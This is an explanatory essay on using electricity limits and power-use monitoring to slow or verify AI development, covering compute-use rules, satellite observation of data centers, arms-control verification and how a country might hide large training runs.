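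A government that wanted to slow AI could refuse grid connections or limit the power that data centers use. This policy would be easy to understand and hard to evade completely, since every chip needs electricity. But it would hurt customers and smaller developers before it stopped larger companies from training new models. Final training runs use so little of a company's power that it could lose half its supply and still train its next model.

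A fixed limit on power would also become weaker each year. If better chips and algorithms keep raising the effective compute from each unit of power 4.2-fold a year, a developer could get 74 times as much from the same power after three years. A government would have to keep lowering the limit to hold AI where it was.

Limits on how companies use their compute could be more precise. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose restricting only the compute used to make AI more capable, leaving the rest for safety research and other work. When a use's purpose is unclear, they would rather count it as improving capabilities than exempt it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes figures on how the company divides its compute. But no one can distinguish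 safety research from work on the next model by metering electricity, so such rules need inspectors inside the companies.

Electricity is more useful for monitoring. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would need huge data centers that other countries could see from space, and Kreps lists energy consumption among the signals governments could use to check on each other. Epoch AI's satellite study of Huawei's Horinger campus shows that this kind of monitoring works, but with limits. Its highest estimate of the site's computing power was about four times its lowest, and the images couldn't show what the chips were used for.

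Arms control often fails because a country can't prove it is keeping an agreement without revealing military secrets. Monitoring electricity use largely avoids this problem, because satellite images and power readings reveal little that rivals don't already know. Inspections inside companies reveal far more. Anthropic redacted parts of the METR assessment to avoid helping other AI developers, and an American company would presumably show Chinese inspectors much less.

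Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose earlier research Katzke and Futerman rely on, are less hopeful. In the collection with Kreps and Brundage, they argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so alike and so widespread. They propose that leading countries and companies form a cartel to set standards that make military AI recognizable, such as watermarks or separate hardware. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is easier to monitor than AI in general because it requires the largest data centers. They admit this would change if developers could spread a training run over many sites, or if better algorithms made the largest data centers unnecessary.

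A country could plausibly hide a large training run by splitting it across several sites or by using more efficient chips. Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, and a run the size of Grok 4's might need only about 0.015 GW on the chips of 2030, which a country could hide in an ordinary industrial park. A treaty that banned training runs above a certain size would therefore need whistleblowers, auditors or monitoring devices in the chips.

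A treaty that limited each country's total AI compute would be much easier to check from outside. For example, if China used Huawei's 910C chips to match the compute of the five largest American owners, it would need about 37 GW of power, more than 30 times as much as the largest data centers each used in early 2026. It couldn't build that much capacity without other countries noticing, and they would have years to respond.
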